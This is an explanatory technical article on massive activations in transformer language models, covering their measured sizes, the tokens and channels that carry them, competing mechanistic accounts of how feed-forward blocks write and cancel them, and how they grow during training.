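# Massive activations in large language models and their consequences for editing hidden states

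## What massive activations are and where they appear

Massive activations are a few extremely large values in the internal state of a transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind most current chatbots. While the model processes a sentence, it holds thousands of numbers for every word, most of them smaller than 1. In many models, a handful of these numbers, at one or two words, reach the hundreds or thousands. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and found at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values at a middle layer. They appear in the same few coordinates, at nearly the same size, whatever the text. They matter to anyone who reads or changes a model's internal state, because a number ten thousand times larger than its neighbours can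 dominate any sum, average or distance that includes it.

### Hidden states, normalization and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many models take a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) before the text. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, with $d = 4{,}096$ in LLaMA2-7B. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, and each of its $d$ coordinates is a channel. Channel 1415, for instance, is the same coordinate for every token at every depth of the model.

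The vectors pass through a stack of blocks of two alternating kinds. An attention block moves information between tokens, while a feed-forward block works on each token by itself. One block of each kind makes a layer, so the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B contain 64 blocks. No block replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that $h$ becomes $h + F(h)$, and after $i$ blocks the residual stream is a running sum:

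$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_i$$

Here $h_1$ is the embedding and each $F$ is the output of one block. The hidden state at a given layer is the sum up to that layer. Because each block only adds to the hidden state, a large number in some channel stays there until a later block adds its negative.

In a pre-norm model, the usual design today, a block does not read the residual stream as it stands. It reads a copy that RMSNorm has rescaled:

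$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the vector $h$, the square root of the sum of its squared channels. The copy always has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. It preserves only the proportions among the channels, so multiplying $h$ by ten does not change the block's input. Real models also multiply each channel of the copy by a learned gain. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the gain out of the formula because the next weight matrix can absorb it. Some older models, such as GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the channels before rescaling.

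An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized copy of every token by three weight matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for it. To update token $t$, the head compares the query of $t$ with the keys of $t$ and of all earlier tokens, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

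with $m$ the length of a query in coordinates. The output $o_t$ is a weighted average of value vectors. Softmax makes all weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so a head has no way of attending to nothing. The first token, which has no predecessors, always gives itself a weight of exactly 1.

Many attention heads place a large share of their weight on a token that carries little meaning, called an attention sink, which is very often the first token in the sequence. Sun and colleagues (2026) count a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token sequence receives more than 0.3 of the attention, averaged over all the tokens that attend. A head that spread its weight evenly would give the first token about 0.07 by this measure (calculated from the definition). Attention sinks and massive activations tend to occur on the same tokens.

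### Three ways to edit a hidden state

Methods that intervene in a running model mostly build on three operations. The simplest is to add a steering vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v$$

Every token that receives the edit moves by the same amount in the same direction, regardless of how long its own vector $h$ is.

Projecting out a direction takes something away instead. For a vector $r$ of length 1,

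$$h \;\to\; h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

The dot product $h \cdot r$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$, and the subtraction removes that component entirely. The edit is larger for tokens whose hidden states extend further along $r$. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) write the same operation as multiplication by the matrix $I - rr^\top$ and use it to remove the direction along which hidden states vary most.

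The third operation overwrites a single value, one channel at one token, with a chosen number. Common choices are zero and the mean of that value over many texts. Overwriting with zero is the same as projecting out the unit vector along that channel, at that token alone. Researchers call both projection and overwriting "ablation" when they use them to find out what depends on the thing removed.

### The criterion and the measured sizes

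Sun and colleagues (2024) offer what they call a loose but broad definition. A value is a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state, where the hidden state covers all tokens of the sequence at one layer. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, turned this into a strict test for a whole model:

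$$\max|h| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \max|h| \ge 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}|h|$$

The table below gives the two largest magnitudes for each of seven models and the channels where they occur. Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the two LLaMA2 models and Mixtral-8x7B. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) measured the other four in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*. They averaged over 100 text samples and did not list medians.

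| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median | Spike channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |
| GPT-2 | 450 | 389 | – | 506, 1591 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 328 | 303 | – | 588, 1016 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 301 | 275 | – | 788, 1384 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,057 | 5,757 | – | 458, 2570 |

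In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 13,000 times the median. The values then fall steeply, with the third and fourth at 802 and 477, the tenth at 46 and the hundredth at 11. The definition has to be loose because of borderline values like the fifth, 157, which passes the threshold of 100 but is only about 785 times the median. Sun and colleagues count four massive activations in this model. LLaMA2-13B has no such borderline value, because its third-largest is 51, far below the second. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of these magnitudes. LLaMA2-13B has smaller massive activations than LLaMA2-7B, while LLaMA2-70B has values above 15,000. In Google's Gemma-3 models, Owen and colleagues found magnitudes too large for 16-bit floating point, which has a maximum of about 65,500, and had to run those models at higher precision.

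The table lists magnitudes, but massive activations also have a fixed sign, which matters when someone adds a vector to them. Over 100 sequences, Sun and colleagues (2024) found averages of +2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. In LLaMA2-13B, the averages were −1,278 and −788, with standard deviations of 15 and 8. The standard deviations were about 1% of the average magnitude in the larger model and under 6% in the smaller. Activations of ordinary size vary far more relative to their average. One at the top 1% of magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

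Independent measurements agree on the channels. For LLaMA2-13B, Raman and colleagues obtained −1,211 and −708 in the same two channels, 4743 and 2100. Sun and colleagues (2026) found spikes at channels 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama 3 8B, two of which are the channels Raman and colleagues list for LLaMA3.1-8B. Related models therefore seem to share spike channels. Channel 2070 spikes in both Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which Sun and colleagues took in 2024 as a hint that the developers had built Mixtral from Mistral. The table's label for channel 1591 needs care because that channel can exist only in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 channels, while the smaller versions of GPT-2 have at most 1,280.

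Sun and colleagues (2026), who worked mainly with Llama and Qwen models, report that when a model has more than one spike channel, the channels rise together and keep nearly the same ratio to one another. The older figures for LLaMA2-7B fit this well. Its four massive activations, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, occupy two channels at two tokens. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to the other, as seems likely, the ratios between the channels work out to 1.69 and 1.68. The largest values in Mixtral-8x7B are harder to pair this way.

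Massive activations occur mainly in the middle layers of the network. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant up to layer 30 of 32. They also begin at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. Not every model shows this pattern of a sudden rise, a plateau and a fall. Owen and colleagues found that the magnitudes keep growing from layer to layer in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models, and rise in several separate steps in the middle of Falcon-2-11B.

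### Which tokens carry them

To find the tokens, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each and sorted them into three groups.

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token of the sequence has massive activations, whatever that token is.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first token has them, and so does the first "strong" delimiter, meaning the first full stop or line break. A text with neither contains two massive activations instead of four.
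- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they occur at the first token, at delimiters including commas, and at some words of little meaning, such as "and", "of" and "from". Some numerals join them in certain contexts, for example the "2" in a date.

Spike tokens are few even in the third group. In long inputs to Mixtral-8x7B, most of them are near the beginning of the sequence. After training to follow instructions, the LLaMA2 and Mistral models still have massive activations of largely the same sizes at largely the same tokens, although Mixtral-8x7B loses those at line breaks.

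Massive activations appear far more reliably at the first position than anywhere else. Sun and colleagues (2026) put every token in a model's vocabulary at position 0 in turn and checked whether it spiked. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens (99.65%) did. Across seven models, the share ranged from 98.40% in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B to 99.93% in Qwen3 8B and 14B. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions. Most tokens that didn't spike at position 0 were rare characters from scripts that hardly appear in the training data, and training had barely moved their embeddings from their random starting values. The first token spikes almost regardless of which token it is because it can attend only to itself.

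Massive activations also appear on the first token when the input is meaningless. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed LLaMA-3.2-1B five random tokens from its vocabulary, without a BOS token. In the example they show, the first token, the Czech word "stejně", developed values of about 400, while the values of the other four stayed ordinary.

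In some model families, massive activations depend on whether the text starts with a BOS token. The 2024 measurements omit the token by default. Adding it did not move the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B, but in Mixtral-8x7B some of them shifted onto the BOS token. Owen and colleagues tested 18 models with and without the token and found a stronger dependence. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only with the BOS token. The Gemma-3 models have them either way, but they are much smaller without it. These models also predict text worse when the token is missing. For Gemma-2-2B on the WikiText corpus, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises from 8 to 57. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the massive activations, because removing a token that the model normally receives changes more than a few large values.

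The same survey found one model without massive activations, OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. It fails the criterion with and without the BOS token, while its predecessor, OLMo-7B, meets it. Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on tokens other than first tokens, delimiters and function words, including "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B.

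Discarding the first token may not remove all massive activations. Delisle and Tan collected hidden states from the middle of several models and computed the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the hidden states vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance, but only 3% when the first position is left out. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it accounts for 99.9% with the first position and 99.7% without it. Qwen-2.5-7B therefore probably has massive activations at later positions too, even though the two largest that Raman and colleagues recorded in it are at position 0.

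Networks that process images also have massive activations, but in less regular places. Sun and colleagues (2024) found them in two vision transformers, the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, at image patches whose location varied from picture to picture. *Mind the Spike* (2026) covers 25 vision-language models, which feed image tokens into a language model, with 300 images each. Image tokens spike inside the language model in ten of the 25. Nine of those ten usually have a single such token per image, with an activation 18 to 378 times the next largest. The exception, Molmo2-8B, has a median of seven such tokens per image.

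### Outlier features and the early history

Massive activations are different from outlier features, which were described earlier and are better known among engineers. An outlier feature is a channel whose values are large at many tokens and in many layers, while a massive activation is a single value at a specific channel and token. Tim Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features in 2022 in work on quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation. A few large values widen the range that the stored numbers must cover, so the small values lose precision.

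Sun and colleagues (2024) checked whether massive activations occur in the same channels as outlier features. They followed Dettmers and colleagues in counting a channel as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such channels and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them were channels with massive activations.

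The thresholds explain much of this result. Two spike tokens in a sequence of 4,096 make up only 0.05% of it, so massive activations alone can never put a channel over the 6% threshold. The definitions allow a channel to count as both, but only if its values at ordinary tokens are large too. The lack of overlap is therefore a finding about two models of one family, and it matters less than the conceptual difference between a value and a channel. In the large version of MAE, a vision transformer, Sun and colleagues saw no massive activations, but channel 927 had uniformly large values at every token.

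Raman and colleagues trace massive activations to the feed-forward blocks, whose outputs go into the residual stream. What they call channel-wise outliers first emerge in the normalization step, and the learned gains of that step produce more of them. Within a layer, massive activations are therefore easiest to see before the normalization and channel-wise outliers after it.

The confusion between massive activations and outlier features dates from work done before either had a settled name. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Olga Kovaleva and colleagues identified a small number of outlier dimensions in the layer outputs of six models of the BERT family, an early group of transformers that read text in both directions. Disabling these dimensions affected less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters but badly disrupted its performance. They found the same phenomenon in four other models, including GPT-2,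 although the damage in those models varied. They attributed it to a combination of large learned scaling factors and biases in the same dimension throughout the model. Because such factors act on every token, these outlier dimensions are closer to outlier features than to massive activations.

Other work from those years came closer to identifying single values at single tokens. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few dimensions near the end of GPT-2 reach magnitudes of 3,000 and dominate standard measures of similarity between representations. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner noticed in 2023 that the first token's vector in GPT-2 grows much faster than those of other tokens. Sun and colleagues (2024) recognized that channel 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, where earlier work had found an outlier normalization weight, is one of the model's two spike channels.

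Their 2024 paper drew the distinction, but later authors have not always kept to it. Sun and colleagues (2026) use the separate terms "spike token" and "spike channel", yet they credit Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations. Mao and colleagues define massive activations as a few hidden channels with exceptionally large magnitudes, without mentioning tokens, although their experiments compare one token with another. Delisle and Tan first describe them as outlier dimensions and limit the large values to a few token positions only in the fuller definition in their background section. Depending on the paper, the term can therefore mean a channel that is large at a large share of tokens or a value that occurs at one or two tokens in four thousand. An edit to the channel affects the whole text in the first case and one or two tokens in the second.

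## How the model writes, carries and cancels them

One or two early blocks write a massive activation, dozens of later blocks barely change it, and one or more of the last blocks cancel it by writing a value of similar size and opposite sign. Sun and colleagues (2026) call the early ones step-up blocks and the late ones step-down blocks. They located these blocks by recording the three largest channel magnitudes at every depth, both in the residual stream and in each block's output. Large values persist in the residual stream through the middle layers, but they appear in block outputs only at the step-up and step-down blocks.

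### From the first write to the cancellation

The table gives the positions for seven models. Block numbers start at 1, with attention blocks odd and feed-forward blocks even, so block 8 is the feed-forward block of layer 4. The entries come from Sun and colleagues, except for the step-up block of Llama 3 8B, which follows from *House of Cards*. In that paper, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced the model's massive activations to the feed-forward block of layer 2.

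| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block, but attention blocks help cancel the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B and both Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen3 14B, a single attention block, number 79, does all of the cancellation. An explanation based on feed-forward blocks therefore accounts better for the writing of massive activations than for their removal.

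Between the early and final layers, residual addition alone keeps the massive activations in place. Sun and colleagues found that the middle blocks' contributions to the spike channels are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, or roughly 2.5 to 25 for a value of 2,500. Raman and colleagues tested the role of addition by removing the residual connections throughout LLaMA-13B, so that each block passed on only its own output. The massive activations at layer 25 disappeared, while those that the early and final layers produce themselves remained. This result is what we would expect if addition carries the values, although the change is drastic because every block then receives inputs it never received in training.

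Raman and colleagues also recorded the signs of the values at both ends. The next table covers the channel with the largest early value in each of their five models and gives the total that the last one or two layers write into it. The sums and remainders are calculated from their averages.

| Model | Channel | Early value | Late values, summed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 788 | −300.5 | +299.8 | −0.8 |
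| GPT-2 | 1591 | −449.8 | +447.0 | −2.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211.0 | +1,238.8 | +27.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 588 | −328.3 | +249.5 | −78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057.4 | +11,866.7 | +2,809.3 |

In the first three models, the late values match the early value to within about 2%. The large surplus in Qwen2.5-7B probably comes from the second step-up block. The early value covers only one write, and a second write of about −2,800 would account for the difference.

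### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

Most current models use a feed-forward block with three weight matrices, a design called SwiGLU. Let $x$ be the normalized copy of a token's hidden state, with length $\sqrt{d}$. The block computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first two matrices turn $x$ into a longer vector, with 11,008 entries in the 7B model that Sun and colleagues trained, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the product back to $d$ channels. Each entry of the longer vector is an intermediate unit. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that belong to unit $i$, and $w_{ki}$ for the weight from unit $i$ to channel $k$. Then channel $k$ of the output is

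$$F(x)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The function SiLU multiplies a number by a sigmoid of itself, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero: 5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03. Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and compared the vector $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ before and after SiLU for every token. In the step-up and step-down blocks, the vectors of spike tokens kept almost the same direction and length. For these tokens one can therefore drop the function and write $g_i \cdot x$ in its place. The output becomes a sum of products of two linear terms, which is a quadratic form:

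$$F(x)_k \approx x^\top U_k\, x = x^\top S_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top, \qquad S_k = \tfrac12\,(U_k + U_k^\top)$$

Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part $S_k$ does not change the result, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions $s_j$ of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with a strength $\lambda_j$, its eigenvalue. The output is then $\sum_j \lambda_j (s_j \cdot x)^2$. For the spike channels of LLaMA2-7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than all the others. Keeping only that term, and using the fact that $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, gives

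$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and the trigger direction $s$.

In a model with $d = 4{,}096$, three tokens of the same length can receive very different values in that channel solely because they point in different directions. A token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 receives $4{,}096 \times 0.5^2\,\lambda = 1{,}024\,\lambda$. A token with a cosine of 0.05 receives about $10\,\lambda$, a hundredth as much, because the output scales with the square of the cosine. A token pointing in a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 1/64 and receive about $\lambda$.

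The formula also explains why the spike channels rise together in fixed ratios. Sun and colleagues found that the matrices $S_k$ of all spike channels have nearly the same leading eigenvector. When they inspected the weights, they saw unusually large entries $w_{ki}$ at certain units, whose rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are almost parallel. A simplified case shows how the two observations fit together. Suppose a single unit $i$ dominates and $u_i = c\,g_i$. Then

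$$S_k \approx c\, w_{ki}\, g_i g_i^\top$$

and its leading eigenvector is $g_i/\lVert g_i \rVert$ for every channel $k$. Only the eigenvalue, $c\,w_{ki}\lVert g_i\rVert^2$, depends on the channel. Two spike channels therefore always stand in the ratio of their two weights from that unit, however strongly the token triggers it.

As a check, Sun and colleagues computed the size of $U_k$, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, for every channel and every feed-forward block of LLaMA2-7B. Every exceptionally large $U_k$ belongs to a spike channel and lies in a step-up or step-down block. In Llama 3 8B, the only channels that stand out by this measure are the three that spike.

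The approximation ignores the sign of $x$, which matters for the dispute described below. A square is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the formula predicts the same output whether a token points along $s$ or directly away from it. In the simplified case, the actual block would produce almost nothing for a token pointing away from $s$, because $g_i \cdot x$ would be negative and SiLU would send it to nearly zero.

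### How a token comes to point in the trigger direction

Because the first token attends only to itself, each attention head simply returns that token's value vector. Summed over the heads, the output of an attention block is

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x) = \Big(\sum_{n} W_O^{(n)} W_V^{(n)}\Big)\, x$$

with $W_V^{(n)}$ the value matrix of head $n$ and $W_O^{(n)}$ the matrix that maps its output back to the residual stream. The queries and keys have dropped out. What remains is one fixed matrix, the same for every prompt, and according to Sun and colleagues it steers the first token towards $s$. At any later position, a head mixes in value vectors from earlier tokens, so the result depends on the text and the same token rarely spikes. This account leaves open why training produces a fixed matrix that points this way.

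Spike tokens don't have to be similar to one another before they reach the step-up block, and in LLaMA2-7B they aren't. For example, two otherwise unrelated vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with $s$ would both trigger the amplifier fully, although their cosine similarity with each other is 0.25.

Delimiters reach the same state in nearly the same way as the first token. Sun and colleagues report that the embeddings of full stops and line breaks are nearly parallel to the learned gains of RMSNorm. Multiplying by the gains therefore makes their normalized copies unusually long in the first few attention blocks, and many heads give most of a delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself. Because its own value vector gets a weight close to 1, the delimiter's representation is multiplied by nearly the same fixed matrix as the first token's and ends up pointing in the same direction.

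An experiment by Oh and colleagues suggests that a delimiter's spike also depends on what precedes it. In a text without a BOS token, Mistral-7B had massive activations at the first full stop and none at the starting position. When they put a BOS token at the start, the massive activations appeared there and no longer at the full stop. When they inserted the BOS token after the full stop, both tokens had them. This would fit the self-attention account if the full stop attends to an earlier BOS token when there is one and otherwise to itself. However, they measured hidden states and attention in layers 16 and 17, long after the step-up block, so their data do not show whether this happens.

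### Rival accounts: a single channel, a normalization step, a few weights

Mao and colleagues dispute the step in which SiLU drops out. They checked it in six models and found that it holds approximately in only one. They also argue that Sun and colleagues paid too little attention to the input of the step-up block, where Mao and colleagues found a much simpler trigger in a single channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is channel 894 of the normalized input to the feed-forward block of layer 2. For the first token of their five-token example, this channel had a value of 8.8, while no other channel exceeded 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0.

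To test whether a large value in channel 894 is enough to produce massive activations, they fed the block artificial inputs that corresponded to no token. They drew all 2,048 values from a heavy-tailed distribution, with random signs, and then swapped the largest value into channel 894. The output showed massive activations, but not when they swapped the largest value into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead. When they made the tail heavier, increasing the largest input value, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400.

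Their explanation considers what happens when one channel $i$ of the input has a very large positive value $z$. Units with a negative gate weight on that channel shut off, and for the others SiLU is close to the identity, so that

$$F(x) \approx z^2 \sum_{j:\; g_{ji} > 0} g_{ji}\, u_{ji}\, w_j$$

where $g_{ji}$ and $u_{ji}$ are the weights of unit $j$ on channel $i$, and $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. For channel 894, unit 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the total when each term is measured by its squared size. The output is therefore almost exactly a multiple of column 1417, and that column has the shape of a massive activation, with a few very large entries. No other input channel of this block depends so heavily on a single unit. Mao and colleagues report the same kind of trigger channel in models from four families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In some models, the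 value has to be strongly negative instead of positive.

The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. Both end in a square, and if the trigger direction $s$ lies along channel 894, then $\lambda(s \cdot x)^2$ reduces to $\lambda z^2$. Sun and colleagues test whether SiLU leaves the whole gate vector nearly unchanged, whereas the argument of Mao and colleagues requires only the decisive unit to pass. A block could shut off thousands of irrelevant units, and so fail the near-identity test, yet still square its input along the trigger direction. If so, the failure in five of six models is evidence against the derivation but not against its main result.

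Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, give the normalization step a larger role. They call the layer where massive activations first appear the Massive Emergence Layer and study it mainly in Qwen3-4B, where it is layer 7. In earlier layers, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block, with its learned gains applied, produces output vectors of similar length for all tokens. At layer 7, the first token's output vector is much longer than the others and is concentrated in channels with large gains. They also measured how concentrated each token's values are in a few coordinates after each of the feed-forward block's three matrices. For all three, the gap between the first token and the rest was largest at layer 7.

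Shi and colleagues then removed the RMSNorm and the feed-forward block of layer 7 in turn. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still appeared and persisted but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token still developed elevated values in the middle layers, but they faded in later layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains massive activations while the RMSNorm sets their scale. However, removing the RMSNorm cannot show that its gains are responsible, because this also removes the rescaling to a fixed length. Halving the length of the input to a quadratic amplifier reduces its output to a quarter, whatever the gains.

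This evidence doesn't contradict the amplifier account either, because Sun and colleagues absorb the gains into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, so the gains already contribute to $\lambda$ and $s$ in their formulas. The second removal is harder to reconcile with the claim that massive activations originate in a single layer, since the first token's values in Qwen3-4B still rose after it. Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks, which shows that more than one block can contribute.

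The studies mostly agree on which layer writes the massive activations. Shi and colleagues report layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, and these layers contain blocks 14 and 8 respectively. In Qwen3-4B, they found the same layer for several kinds of task and for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. The studies disagree on Llama. Shi and colleagues report layer 6 for Llama3.1-8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version, while Oh and colleagues report layer 2 for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Different ways of counting layers cannot explain a gap of four. Shi and colleagues also mention large values in the last two layers but don't explain them. These are probably the opposite-signed outputs of step-down blocks.

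In 2024, two groups approached the same mechanism through the weights. One of them, Mengxia Yu and colleagues, introduced the term "super weights" for individual entries of $W_{\text{down}}$. Sun and colleagues cite this work for the link between such weights and massive activations, and for the parallel rows that their own analysis found. In the notation above, a super weight corresponds to an exceptionally large $w_{ki}$, which connects a decisive unit $i$ to a spike channel $k$. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tests whether a model can be trained effectively by changing only the 100 to 8,192 largest such entries and freezing all other parameters. A variant also trains each entry's eight neighbours in the matrix. The approach failed, so a weight can be important to a model's operation without being a useful place to change what the model does.

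Oh and colleagues looked one step earlier, at the rows $g_i$ and $u_i$. They fed a model the BOS token, took the $k$ intermediate units with the largest values in the layer where massive activations begin, and called the rows of those units massive weights. With $k = 5$ in Llama 3 8B, these are 40,960 numbers, or 0.0005% of all parameters. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.75 to 104.57 and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they instead kept these five pairs of rows and set all other rows of the same two matrices to zero, perplexity rose only to 10.15 and accuracy fell only to 71.0%. In Llama 3 70B, zeroing the massive weights raised perplexity from 2.68 to over 11,000, while zeroing the other rows raised it only to 3.47. Zeroing the other rows still cut accuracy from 80.1% to 59.4%, however.

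Oh and colleagues infer that pre-training concentrates learning on these weights. The results also fit a narrower explanation, that the model can lose most of one early feed-forward block because dozens of others remain, but needs the weights that write the massive activations because no other block writes them. The dependence also varies between models. In the smaller Llama models, a single pair of rows nearly restores the original accuracy. Mixtral-8x7B has eight alternative feed-forward networks per layer and sends the BOS token almost exclusively to one of them at the critical layer. Zeroing the top 50 pairs in that network weakens the model but does not break it completely.

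A result by Raman and colleagues is difficult to reconcile with these figures. They replaced the massive activations with zero at the same point in the block, after the gate and up projections have been multiplied, and the perplexity of LLaMA3.1-8B on WikiText rose only from 6.9 to 7.1. Replacing the massive activations at the output of the block raised it to about 21,600. Yet they also report that the first intervention eliminates massive activations everywhere downstream, in which case the two should do similar harm. Oh and colleagues disable whole units for every token, while Raman and colleagues overwrite only values that meet the size criterion, but that difference alone does not obviously explain a gap this wide.

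### How they grow during training

Massive activations are absent from a newly initialized model and develop in the course of training. Gallego-Feliciano (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, traced their growth in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published about 150 intermediate checkpoints for each. The quantity measured was the ratio $r$ of the largest activation to the median, which follows a curve with five adjustable parameters:

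$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x_t} \ln x_t + K, \qquad x_t = \tau t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step. The logarithm produces a fast early rise, and the exponential factor eventually pulls the ratio back towards $K$. Across 188 layers, the curve accounted for 98.4% of the variance on average. However, a flexible curve can fit the growth closely without explaining why it happens, and using a ratio can mislead.

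For *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained three small models from scratch, with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters. In one layer of the smallest, the ratio of the massive activation to the median climbed steadily to about 400. The massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

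Chance largely determines which channels carry massive activations. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random training seed and found no overlap among the spike token's three largest channels, which were 357, 130 and 966 in one version; 110, 345 and 27 in another; and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. The channels settle early in training. Pythia-410m's final top three were the three largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward. Models that share spike channels, such as Llama 3 8B and LLaMA3.1-8B, therefore probably also share some of their training or initialization.

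The concentration into a few channels takes much longer. At step 16,000, the top three channels of Pythia-410m made up 55% of the squared length of the spike token's vector, rising to 99% by the end of training. These channels gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so their growth was more than a transfer from the other channels.

According to McClendon and colleagues, weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, limits the growth. When they continued training without weight decay from a checkpoint near the peak, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual declining one. This causal comparison concerns the median. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off rather than falling.

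For the massive activation, the evidence comes from a series of runs with different decay coefficients. Let $w$ stand for the weights that write into its channel, and assume that its magnitude $m$ is proportional to their length $\lVert w \rVert$. Each training step pushes $w$ outwards with some force and shrinks it in proportion to $\beta\,\lVert w \rVert$, where $\beta$ is the decay coefficient. Growth stops when the two balance. If the outward force varies as $m^q$, the balance gives

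$$m^q \propto \beta\, m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \beta^{-1/(1-q)}$$

The measured peaks scale approximately as $\beta^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay coefficient halves the peak. This implies $q = -1$, so the outward force weakens as the activation grows. Because the exponent comes from the same measurements, they cannot confirm the model by themselves. However, a force proportional to $1/m$ also implies that $\lVert w \rVert$ should grow as the square root of time while decay is still negligible. McClendon and colleagues observed this growth before the peak.

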